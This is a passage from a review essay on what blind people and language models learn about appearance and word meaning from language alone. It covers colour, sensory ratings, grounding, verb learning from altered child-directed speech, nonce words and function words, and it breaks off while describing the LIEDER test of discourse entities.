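Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals*, counted how often the 30 animals appeared with each colour in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most was not the typical one. Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the animal its typical colour. So blind people's scattered answers about colour are what one would expect if they had learned from descriptions, which are scattered too.

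The effect can be strong. Suppose people talk about 10,000 elephants, 9,990 grey and 10 white. If they mention a grey elephant's colour one time in a thousand and a white elephant's colour every time, they will say "grey elephant" about ten times and "white elephant" ten times. A learner who only counted these phrases would conclude that half of all elephants are white.

Reporting bias also makes the two accounts predict different errors. Someone who learns by counting should be confidently wrong about colour, believing for example that elephants are white and sheep are black. Someone who infers appearance from category should be unsure, because being a mammal does not determine an elephant's colour. In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny checked the colours that blind participants had named for their piles. Their answers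 varied more than those of sighted participants, but they still gave the typical colour more often than the most common untypical one, so they had not learned the colours by counting alone.

The subtitles help explain why counting fails. "Lion" often appears with "red" because of the Red Lion Hotel, "panther" with "pink" because of the cartoon, and "hippo" with "pink" because of talk about hippos' milk. A person who hears "this crow is white" understands that the crow is unusual, and so also learns something about ordinary crows. This requires thinking about why the speaker mentioned the colour.

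Ostarek and colleagues seem to have removed the original argument against learning from description, since people can find colour easy to describe and still not mention it. However, film subtitles may not resemble what blind children hear, and Kelli knew the colours of milk and grass. The errors about hippos and giraffes still favour inference from category. Ostarek and colleagues think that learning from description and inference from category depend on each other, because a person has to learn from somebody's words that a crow is a bird. That is probably the most sensible position, and Kim and colleagues seem to have little to lose by accepting it.

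### How many colours does a fairy tale book have?

Blind people can learn some facts about colour only by being told. They couldn't work out by reasoning, for example, that American school buses are yellow. But Bedny's group has since found that blind people can reason about how many colours a thing is likely to have.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025) gave 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults the names of manufactured objects and asked how many colours each one has. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours are useful for one object and useless or distracting for the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the first kind, by the same amount. The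 number of colours they gave an object correlated with how useful a separate group had rated colourfulness for it (0.82 for blind participants, 0.84 for sighted participants). Blind participants explained their answers by what the maker wanted. One said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

The blind participants agreed with sighted people somewhat less than sighted people agreed with one another (0.59 against 0.72), so seeing objects such as fairy tale books still helps. But the result fits well with the idea that blind people infer how colourful objects are. If they were relying on memorised descriptions, they would need to have heard how colourful dozens of ordinary objects are.

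Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both groups, and it also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. It was badly wrong on a few items. For example, it gave tape for scrapbooking far more colours than people did. Its explanations don't show how it produced its answers. For the instruction manual, for example, it wrote about what most manuals "I've seen" look like. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasons about makers' purposes or has just learned from enough text to imitate people who do.

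A large model has an advantage over a blind person because it has read far more, so it can accumulate rare plain statements, such as one in an encyclopaedia that aardvarks are brown. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, while half of the blind participants in one study called bananas yellow. Smaller models do worse. According to Hauptman and colleagues, *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found that raw frequency led some of them to answer "green" for bananas. Reporting bias therefore seems to be a serious obstacle for a learner with a modest amount of text, but less so for one with a great deal.

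### What text-only models know about the senses

The early evidence on models concerned how colours relate to one another, which can be known without knowing the colour of any particular thing. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that the vectors language models give to colour words are arranged rather like the colours in human perception. The vector for "red", for example, tends to lie near the one for "orange" and far from the one for "green", just as people see red as closer to orange than to green. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported in 2022 that GPT-3 could also handle relations between directions in an altered world. Given some of the compass directions in a world that had been rotated, it could work out which way was south. Philosophers dispute whether knowing how colours relate to one another amounts to knowing what "red" means.

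Later studies asked models to rate words the way psychologists ask people to. For example, people rate on a scale how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or by using their hands. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with those of more than 4,000 people on 18 scales. Seven scales had no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Six were about the senses, and five were about actions with a part of the body.

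For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agree with one another. The four models met that standard in 16 of 28 cases on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the sensory and action scales. The pattern is clear, but these models are several generations old, and a rating test measures only how well a model predicts the number people will choose.

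*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that some of the shortfall comes from how models rate words. At first, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation with people's of about 0.5 at best, and −0.08 for sight. After further training on people's ratings of 2,358 words, its correlations on a separate set of words rose above 0.8 for 7 of the 11 senses and body parts. Training on ratings of Dutch words also improved its ratings of English ones. A few thousand ratings can't have taught the model what all the other words stand for, so it must already have had relevant knowledge that it wasn't using. Some of the gain may come only from learning how people use the scale. Taste improved least, to 0.56, and training on questions and answers about the senses, without ratings, improved its ratings little.

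### Asking a model to "see"

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, also found that a model's knowledge depends on how it is prompted. They used the Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text. They gave a model a Wikipedia caption, let it write 128 more tokens, and averaged the vectors it computed along the way. Some prompts asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, others asked it to imagine hearing it, and others asked for neither.

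They then compared the result with DINOv2, a network that had learned only from images and had never met a word. Nobody can compare the two networks' vectors directly, because the numbers in them mean different things. But each network has its own view of which items are alike. Take 1,024 captions and the pictures that go with them. For each caption, list the *k* captions closest to it in the language model, and for its picture, list the *k* pictures closest to it in the image network. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common:

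$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *N*ₖ(*i*) is the first list for item *i* and *N′*ₖ(*i*) is the second. If *k* is 10 and the two lists for a dish of fried rice share three items, that dish scores 0.3.

Asking the largest model to imagine seeing raised its agreement with the image network and lowered its agreement with a network trained on sounds. Asking it to imagine hearing did the opposite. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried rice dish, and no cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in Korea. When asked to imagine seeing, it described the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the nearest captions were other food.

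The cue improved the agreement only when the model generated text. When the researchers took the vectors from the prompt alone, the cue lowered the agreement. Rewriting the model's text to remove the sensory words also lowered it, as did adding ten random visual words to a caption, so the details had to suit the scene. When another model answered 2,334 questions about pictures from captions alone, a prompt to imagine seeing raised its score slightly, from 64.8 to 67.1.

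The word "perceive" in the title is a bit too strong. The model had stored knowledge of what fried rice looks like, and the cue got it to write that knowledge down. This complicates the low sensory ratings, since a model that answers with only a number doesn't write down what it has stored.

### Does training on images help?

The evidence on whether learning from images helps is mixed. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers on the 2025 ratings study work, GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, matched human ratings significantly better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM on scales to do with vision and on related ones such as touch. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images. Researchers also disagree about which group GPT-4 belongs to, since Hauptman and colleagues used a version of it as their text-only model. GPT-4o-mini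 did worst on sight, though it can process pictures.

A cleaner comparison is between a text-only model and the image-and-text model built on top of it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared four such pairs on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. The questions included whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. The versions trained on images scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best of all the models tested scored 69%, and people scored 86%.

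The models did worst on questions about vision, but many of those questions involved rotating a symbol or folding a shape, so they tested spatial reasoning as much as knowledge of how things look. The gain from images may also be small because engineers usually add them to a finished language model, which has already learned from text that pineapples are rough and rose tea is fragrant.

### From words to pictures

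In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model learns about categories from text helps it when it is given pictures. They joined DINOv2, an image network, to small Qwen3 language models. They kept both networks fixed and trained only a connecting piece that turns DINOv2's output into input for the language model. Any knowledge about words therefore had to come from the language model's earlier training on text.

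They trained the connection on photographs of 1,216 kinds of thing, with questions like "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, they left out every question that named a broader category, such as "animal" or "bird". When they then asked about these categories using new photographs, the system did better than chance at, for example, recognising that a picture of a sparrow contained a bird, though it had never been given a picture labelled "bird". With a randomly weighted language model instead, the system could still learn the specific names but did little better than chance on the broader categories.

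To test whether the language model was applying a rule, "if it's a crow, it's a bird", to whatever the connection identified as a crow, the researchers mixed up the labels before training. In one version, they gave bird names to pictures of other birds, so that "crow" meant a penguin. The system did about as well as before. In another, they gave the names to pictures of unrelated things, so that "crow" meant a kayak and "cardinal" meant hummus. If the language model had been applying the rule, it should have called the kayak a bird. It mostly didn't, and performance fell sharply.

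The pictures in a category therefore have to resemble one another for the knowledge from text to carry over. The system also did better on categories whose members look more alike, while how well the language model knew a category from text had no detectable effect. In a smaller test, the researchers swapped whole categories, so that pictures of vegetables got the names of birds. The pictures in each category still resembled one another, so the model could learn to call vegetables birds. The system scored 51.5 out of 100, which was not significantly different from its 57.5 with the correct labels. Chance was 34.7.

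These were small models answering yes-or-no questions, but a larger one with 8 billion weights showed the same dependence on visual resemblance. The researchers also tried to test whether a model trained on pictures of things below other things could answer questions about "above", but had to give up because the models never learned to answer questions about spatial relations.

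## Sentence structure and verb meaning: models trained on altered child-directed speech

Children can work out roughly what a new verb means from the sentence around it, as those who heard "Jane blicked the baby!" did. But experimenters choose such sentences carefully. In ordinary talk, children hear verbs such as "think" and "want" during meals and games, and it is less clear how much a learner could tell about the verbs' meanings from the sentences alone.

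### Guessing verbs from silent videos

Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, measured how much information ordinary talk to toddlers contains. They filmed mothers playing with children aged 18 to 24 months, turned off the sound, and put a beep wherever the mother said a certain common word. 84 students watched the clips and tried to name the word. After six beeps, they had identified 45% of the nouns and 15% of the verbs. Nobody guessed eight of the 24 verbs, including "know", "think", "like" and "say".

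The difference depended on how easily a word brings an image to mind. When other students rated the words on this, every noun except "thing" scored above every verb except "hammer". Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, whether a word was a noun or a verb made no further difference. Watching works for words that name visible things, and most of the nouns that mothers use with toddlers name such things.

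In a later experiment, Gillette and colleagues gave groups of 20 students different kinds of information about 24 common verbs:

| What the students had | Verbs they guessed |
|---|---|
| Silent videos | 7.7% |
| The nouns from each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5% |
| Silent videos and the nouns | 29% |
| The sentences, with nonsense words for every noun and verb | 51.7% |

The last group had only word order, function words and word endings. In an invented example, "The rabbit wants to eat the carrots" would become something like "The blick daxes to GORP the feps", and the students had to say what GORP meant. They got about half the verbs right without seeing the scene or knowing what anyone was talking about. Two other groups, who had the real nouns in their proper places, one with the videos and one without, did better.

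But the students already knew all these verbs. Their guesses show that the sentences contain enough information to identify a verb, but not that someone who doesn't know the verb could learn it from them. Testing that requires a learner who doesn't know the verbs yet and a way to remove sentence structure from the learner's input.

### Taking structure out of the training text

Researchers can control the sentences a language model learns from in ways they can't with a child, for example by scrambling them. They change or remove one feature of a body of text, train a new model on it from scratch, and compare that model with one trained on the original. If everything else is the same, the change in the text explains any difference in what the models learn. Researchers call this controlled rearing, or filtered corpus training when they remove sentences.

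Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, used this method to test syntactic bootstrapping. They trained small models on about 10 million tokens of speech to children, taken from a large collection of transcripts called CHILDES. Some of the models had the RoBERTa design, which fills in hidden words, and the others had the GPT-2 design, which predicts the next word. Each kind of model learned from three versions of the text:

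| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
| Other content words replaced | you can eat your one when it's built |
| Word order shuffled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |

In the second version, the main verb stays where it is, and random words of the same part of speech replace the nouns, adjectives, adverbs and other verbs. A model can still learn that "eat" comes between someone and something, but not that people eat supper. In the third version, a model can learn that "eat" and "supper" go together, but not which one does what to the other. All three versions are the same length, so no model has the advantage of more text.

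Zhu and colleagues tested all the models on unaltered sentences. For the RoBERTa models, they hid the main verb in about 110,000 sentences and counted an answer as correct only if the model's top prediction, out of a vocabulary of 30,000, was the original verb. For "Can you ___ me more?", the only correct answer was "tell".

The GPT-2 models can't use the words after a gap, so the researchers tested them with minimal pairs instead. The researchers replaced the main verb with another of similar frequency and checked whether the model gave the original sentence a higher probability. For example, "if you don't want a new mother you better be good" should be more probable than the same sentence with "push" or "listen" in place of "want". The altered sentence might occasionally make sense too, so they used five replacement verbs for each sentence.

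Both kinds of model learned verbs best from the original text, less well from the text with replaced words, and worst from the shuffled text. So the words near a verb and the sentence structure around it both help models learn it, but losing the structure harms learning more.

They then compared the verbs that Gillette and colleagues had classed as physical, such as "push" and "eat", with those classed as mental, such as "see", "want" and "think". In the GPT-2 models, shuffling lowered accuracy by 9 points on mental verbs and 5 points on physical verbs. The RoBERTa models also lost more on mental verbs. Gleitman's hypothesis predicts this larger loss on mental verbs. Replacing the content words hurt the RoBERTa models more on physical verbs than on mental ones, but the GPT-2 models showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of verb. Zhu and colleagues could not explain this.

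### Does shuffling simply do more damage?

Zhu and colleagues also tested nouns, to check whether shuffling simply removes more information of every sort than replacing words does. They made a new version of the text by changing the words around a noun, so that the example became "you can say your supper when it's trapped", and tested whether models could supply the right noun. This time the models trained on replaced words did worst, and those trained on shuffled text did second worst. So shuffling harms verb learning more than noun learning.

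This answer is good but incomplete, because the two experiments replaced different words. The amount of replacement also matters. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, repeated the verb experiment with GPT-2 models and reported that replacement changed only 10.3% of the words in speech to children, where sentences average fewer than five words. Shuffling can move nearly every word. Replacement changed more of the words in text with longer sentences, and it also did more harm there. So the size of the gap that Zhu and colleagues found probably depends in part on how little their replacement changed. The finding that shuffling does more harm than replacement seems more reliable, since it also held when Padovani and colleagues used Wikipedia, where replacement changed 26.3% of the words.

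Their models picked the right verb 92.9% of the time after training on ordinary speech to children, and about 80% of the time after training on shuffled speech. Chance was 50%, so a model can evidently learn a lot about verbs from which words appear together, even if it has never been trained on a sentence in its normal order.

Unfamiliar word order, rather than weaker knowledge of verbs, may explain some of the loss in the models trained on shuffled text, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The test sentences were all in normal order, which was new to these models. The same was true of the noun tests, where they did better than the models trained on replaced words.

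### Is predicting a verb the same as knowing what it means?

A model could put "tell" in the right gap without knowing anything about telling. Zhu and colleagues defend their tests by appealing to Harris's distributional hypothesis. They also point out that Gillette and colleagues judged people the same way, by whether they named the right word.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. A student who wrote down "think" already knew what thinking is, so the answer was a fair sign of having found the meaning. A model can reject "if you don't listen a new mother" just because "listen" doesn't take an object. The test therefore partly measures knowledge of sentence patterns, which shuffling removed from the training text, so it is unsurprising that models trained on the shuffled text did worse.

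The experiments are good evidence that models learn which kinds of sentences a verb appears in. They are much weaker evidence that models infer something about the verb's meaning from those sentences, which syntactic bootstrapping also requires. The result for mental verbs doesn't settle the question, because verbs like "think" and "want" also have some of the most distinctive sentence patterns. Zhu and colleagues claim only that models and people rely on the same kinds of information, and leave open whether they use it in the same way.

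Padovani and colleagues tried to check that the sentence pairs measure real knowledge of verbs. They tested models on pairs built from the kind of text the models were trained on and on pairs built from another kind, and the models did well only when the two matched. They took this as a sign that the models had learned the verb patterns of their own kind of text. It could also be a reason to doubt the test. Someone who learned what "tell" means from speech to children should recognise it in a newspaper, so a test that models pass only on familiar kinds of text may be measuring the patterns of that kind of text as much as the meanings of verbs.

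The researchers also tracked the models during training. The models' choice of verbs improved early, while their grasp of agreement stayed near chance. Agreement is what makes "the painter in front of the waiter enjoys" right and "the painters in front of the waiter enjoys" wrong. After one pass through the child-directed speech, the models scored almost 80% on verbs and less than 60% on agreement. This seems to count against the idea that learners pick up grammar before verbs, but Padovani and colleagues were cautious about the result because agreement is a small part of grammar. A model could learn that "put" needs an object and a place well before it learns when to add an "s".

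### Is speech to children especially good for learning verbs?

Adults speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences, and some researchers think this helps children learn. In 2021, Guanghao You and colleagues argued that speech to children suits verb learning so well that a learner can pick up meanings from it without much grammar. They used a simple program that learns a vector for each word, and tested whether it could identify verbs that describe causing something to happen.

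Padovani and colleagues tested this more broadly by training models on equal amounts of speech to children, conversation between adults, general written English and Wikipedia. If You and colleagues were right, shuffling should have harmed the models trained on speech to children least. Shuffling lowered these models' accuracy by 13 points. The loss was 3.2 points greater for models trained on general written English and 1.2 points greater for those trained on Wikipedia, but no different for those trained on conversation between adults. So speech in general seems to have this advantage, and it is small.

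These results are about what the text contains, and they may not apply to children. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed models trained on realistic amounts of language to study how children learn grammar. They found no consistent benefit from training on speech, or on speech to children, even though children hear little else. They also point out that a child hears each sentence once, while these models usually go through their training text several times. Zhu and colleagues' models went through it five times.

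### Learning a new verb from one sentence

Each verb had appeared many times in the training data of all these models. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, tested what a model learns about a verb from one sentence. They trained small models on about 4 million words of speech to American children, then added the invented word "pilked" to the vocabulary with a random vector. They then trained each model briefly on one sentence containing "pilked", updating none of its weights except that vector.

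Misra and Kim asked whether a learner who hears a verb in one pattern will accept it in another. English speakers can say "Mikaylah gave Luna a treat" or "Mikaylah gave a treat to Luna", but not every verb works both ways. "I donated the library the book" sounds wrong. After training a model on sentences that used the made-up verb "pilked" in one pattern, they put the verb into real sentences of the other pattern and measured the probability the model assigned to them.

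The first check was whether the models behaved like children in existing experiments. Children of about three who hear a new verb in the pattern "gave Luna a treat" tend to use it in the pattern "gave a treat to Luna", but they are much less willing to do the reverse. The models showed the same asymmetry and matched two other findings about children.

Misra and Kim then varied the single sentence in every way they could, which would be impractical with children. The thing given and the recipient could each be a pronoun or a full phrase, living or not, definite or indefinite, and already mentioned or new, and either could be the longer of the two. After they discarded combinations that make no sense, 756 remained for each pattern, from which they built 36,288 sentences.

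The models extended the verb more readily when the sentence followed the usual English order, with short, definite and already familiar things first. For example, "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" helped more than "Mark pilked a cup with water her". The first of the two phrases after the verb mattered about three times as much as the second.

A possible reason is that listeners learn from an awkward choice of words. If Jenny says she "pilked a cup with no lid to me", a listener might infer that "pilk" doesn't allow "pilked me a cup with no lid", which most people would find smoother. Linguists call this kind of inference preemption. The standard example is that children stop saying "goed" because adults always say "went" instead. Misra and Kim offer their results as predictions about children, and describe experiments that could test them.

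### What nobody says

Other evidence suggests that models are poor at preemption. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) studied verbs like "laugh" in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. Children sometimes say things like "Tom laughed me" and later stop, although adults rarely correct them. If preemption is the reason, they stop because they keep hearing "made me laugh" instead.

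Wang and colleagues trained models on altered copies of CHILDES. For "laugh", they removed the 99 sentences like "made me laugh" from one copy and 99 other uses of "laugh" from another. If models learned by preemption, seeing "made me laugh" would teach them that "laughed me" is wrong, so models trained without "made me laugh" should have given "Tommy laughed me" a higher probability than the other models did. For most of the six verbs tested, they gave such sentences a lower probability. Wang and colleagues think the models had treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me", because verbs like "boil" appear in both patterns ("made the water boil" and "boiled the water"). When the researchers removed sentences like "made me laugh" for every verb at once, a weak effect of preemption appeared.

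This does not directly contradict Misra and Kim. Wang and colleagues assumed that "made me laugh" always competes with "laughed me", but they acknowledge that it may not. Misra and Kim varied how strongly a sentence favoured one pattern over the other, and a model may need such details to treat one pattern as evidence against the other.

Much larger models have a similar weakness. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, four sentences that made an invented verb's meaning clear. In one set, a baker "blesped" a loaf in exchange for two pounds, so "blesp" means something like "sell". In another, a conveyor belt "brulmed" boxes across a warehouse, so "brulm" means something like "transport". The models then had to choose between "Sarah blesped the document to her sister" and "Sarah blesped her sister the document",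 or the same pair with "brulmed".

English speakers can shorten "sold the document to her sister" to "sold her sister the document", but they avoid "pulled her sister the trailer". A model that followed this rule would accept the shorter pattern about half the time for "blesped", an invented verb of giving or selling, and almost never for "brulmed", an invented verb of pulling or carrying. With real verbs, GPT-5.4 chose the shorter pattern 37.5% of the time for giving and selling and 15% for pulling and carrying. With invented verbs, the gap narrowed to 32.5% against 20%. GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of 22.5 points, but in the other five models the gap was 5 points or less, and in one it was reversed. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of these five, chose each pattern exactly half the time even for real verbs, as would a model that always picked the first option.

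The test had only 40 items, and Bonial and colleagues compared the models with what earlier research on real verbs suggests, without asking people to judge the invented ones. But the models did understand the verbs. When asked directly which kind of verb each one was, every model was right every time.

The same happened with adjectives, for which there are human results to compare. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat". In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg, people put invented adjectives of the "asleep" kind before a noun 62% of the time, compared with 88% for other invented adjectives. GPT-5.4 also avoided "the asleep cat", but it accepted phrases like "the asneld cat" 75% of the time, slightly more often than phrases with other invented adjectives (65%).

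Bonial and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the next words but gives no direct signal about sentences that people could have said and didn't. This can't be the full explanation, because the models did avoid "the asleep cat". They seem to have learned that particular words don't appear in certain patterns, without extending this to new words of the same kind.

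## Articles and other function words as cues

The students in Gillette's experiment saw sentences in which every noun and verb was a nonsense word, and they correctly guessed about half of the verbs they were asked about. They worked on one verb at a time, and all of the verbs were common. In *Rapid learning of word meanings from distributional and morpho-syntactic cues*, De Luca and Lupyan tested a situation closer to that of a learner who knows no content words.

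### A story made of invented words

De Luca and Lupyan took a 604-word children's story about why crickets chirp and replaced all the content words with nonce words, keeping the function words, the word order and endings such as "-ed" and "-s". One sentence now begins "He thecked up into a dweave luk". A reader can gather that thecking is something a male character did, and that a dweave luk is something he could get into.

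After reading the story once, 32 adults chose the part of speech of each of nine nonce words from three options, and then its meaning from three more. They did better on both questions than 36 people who had not read the story. For example, 38% of the readers correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", and none of the others did. Because the readers were choosing from a list, knowing that the stronk kept doing things may have been enough to get the answer right.

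A second experiment tested rare English words such as "lollop". In it, 207 people read versions of the story with different shares of the other content words replaced, and another 39 answered the questions without reading any story. Unlike in the first experiment, participants saw all nine possible answers at once.

| Other content words replaced | Right part of speech | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
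| None | 75% | 69% |
| 40% | 67% | 60% |
| 60% | 65% | 59% |
| 90% | 53% | 44% |
| All | 55% | 45% |
| (Had not read the story) | 50% | 41% |

With 90% or more of the words replaced, the readers did not do reliably better than people who had not read the story. A third experiment went back to asking about the part of speech first, and the readers again did better, by 59% to 47% on part of speech and 50% to 39% on meaning. But when De Luca and Lupyan counted only the answers with the right part of speech, the readers had no reliable advantage on meaning, unlike in the first experiment.

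There is fairly good evidence that adults can learn from grammar whether an unfamiliar word names a thing, an action or a quality, provided they are asked the right question. The evidence that they learn anything more specific is much weaker. The participants also already knew English, and the experiments can't separate the effects of function words from those of word order and word endings.

### Models and blanked-out text

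Language models do far better than people seem to at a similar task. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced the content words in a passage about American law with nonsense words, so that part of it read "sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this as federal law having supremacy over any conflicting state law, which is almost exactly what the original said. Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well when the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", which hid even which words were repeated.

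Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested this on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They scored how similar each translation by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.59. Comparing each translation with a different passage of the same genre gave 0.43, so the model recovered more than the general style, though its translations were often far from the original. Passages with a larger share of function words were translated more accurately.

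Some of this is memory. GPT-5.1 restored a passage of *Great Expectations* almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. But it also did well on some unpublished student essays. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, the model scored 0.69 on those from sources it had probably been trained on and 0.61 on the new ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few pairs. Models that had only learned to predict text could not do the task, and only models that reason in writing before answering did it well.

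Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare the pattern of function words to a fingerprint, which the model matches to kinds of text it has learned from. Given a disguised post about American football with the numbers left in place, Gemini worked out that "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" meant 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it replaced the Steelers with the Giants and the Dolphins with the Eagles. Another model turned a disguised question about whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw into one about whether the seasoning MSG is safe. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", it wrote about Dutch smoked beef instead.

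This task is easier than learning about a wug in one important way, because the nonce words stood for ordinary English words that the model could try to recover. The more common the original word was, the better the model did. The ten words it recovered best included "think", "know", "want" and "tell", and nouns were among the hardest, the reverse of the pattern for Gillette's students, who watched silent videos. A novel entity has no English name to recover. The model can only find the familiar thing that best fits the context, which will mislead it if wugs are unlike anything familiar.

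### Training models on altered function words

All these readers, human and machine, already knew English grammar well. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, studied how function words help a learner acquire grammar, looking at three properties that researchers had proposed as helpful.

One is frequency. A language has few function words, but they make up a large share of any text. Another is that function words reliably go with particular kinds of word, as "the" goes with nouns. Yang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when one can easily predict what a word will be connected to:

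$$H(X \mid Y=y) = -\sum_{x} p(x \mid y)\log_2 p(x \mid y)$$

Here *p*(*x* | *y*) is the probability that a word of class *y* is connected to a word of class *x*. If articles were connected only to nouns, their entropy would be 0. If nouns were connected equally often to articles, adjectives, verbs and prepositions, their entropy would be 2. The last property is that function words tend to come at the edge of a phrase, as "in" does in "in the garden".

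The researchers found all three properties in data from 186 languages. In the median case, 95% of function words stood at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of content words. They then made altered copies of English Wikipedia text, each with one property damaged, and trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on each copy. They tested the models on BLiMP, a standard set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, so chance was 50%. They altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text.

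| Training text | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden | 72.7% |
| Only five function words, one for each class | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden | 70.9% |
| Ten invented variants of each function word | thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden | 69.7% |
| Function words moved away from the edges of phrases | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden | 69.7% |
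| Each function word chosen by the word after it | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden | 67.4% |
| Function words shuffled | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden | 67.0% |
| No function words | dog happily chasing dog garden | 60.7% |

The models learned best from ordinary English. Breaking the link between function words and the words they go with hurt learning more than moving the function words or changing how many there were. The models learned almost as well from the version with five function words, and the difference may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that function words work best when they are common enough to be reliable but varied enough to be informative.

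The 12-point loss without function words probably overstates how much they help with learning. The test sentences for that model had no function words either, so it had less to go on when judging them. And some of its grammar was unharmed. It scored 94.8% on matching words like "himself" and "herself" to the right person, the same as the model trained on ordinary English. (The researchers had not counted pronouns as function words, so these were still in the text.)

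Yang and colleagues tested whether function words help a model learn grammar, not whether they help it learn what things are like. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a well-formed sentence to an ill-formed one, and a model could do that perfectly without having learned that dogs are animals or that gardens have plants. The two kinds of learning may be connected if, as Gleitman thought, learners have to find the phrases in a sentence before they can learn words from it. But nobody has shown this by removing function words and then testing what a model learned about meaning. The earlier experiments in which shuffled text harmed verb learning don't show it either, because the shuffled text still contained all the function words and the content words were scrambled too.

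Another kind of experiment deletes function words from the prompts of models that are already trained. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that this consistently lowers performance. The deleted words may have been informative, but the drop could have another cause. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing "the" from prompts made almost no difference, while removing "a" did harm. The researchers speculated that models use uninformative words as places to store intermediate results. If so, removing "a" could hurt a model even where the word adds nothing to the meaning.

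### How "a dog" introduces a dog

One job of articles is to signal that there is a new thing to keep track of. After "John owns a dog", a speaker can then say "The dog is cute." That continuation is odd after "John doesn't own a dog", because that sentence doesn't introduce a dog. Linguists call the things that a conversation has introduced "discourse entities".

This is a tendency of "a" under negation, with exceptions. Someone can say "John didn't see a dog that was lying in the road" and then add that the dog bit him. But a listener who hears "John doesn't own a wug" normally learns nothing about any particular wug.

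In 2022, Sebastian Schuster and Tal Linzen tested whether models can tell when a phrase like "a dog" introduces something that later sentences can refer to. After "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", a model should assign a higher probability to "His dog follows him everywhere" than to "His cat follows him everywhere". GPT-2 and GPT-3 did better than chance, but even GPT-3 got every ordering of the two animals and the two clauses right barely half the time.

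Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, designed a test to find out where the difficulty lay. They combined four contexts with two continuations:

| Context | "The dog is very cute." | "The dogs are very cute." |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | fits | odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | fits | odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | odd | fits |
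| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | odd | odd |

To get all of these right, a model has to treat "the dog" as requiring exactly one dog, "the dogs" as requiring several, and the second "a dog" as introducing a second dog. Zhu and Frank compared the probabilities that seven models gave to the fitting and the odd combinations in 16 sets of sentences, and asked 80 people to rate the same sentences.

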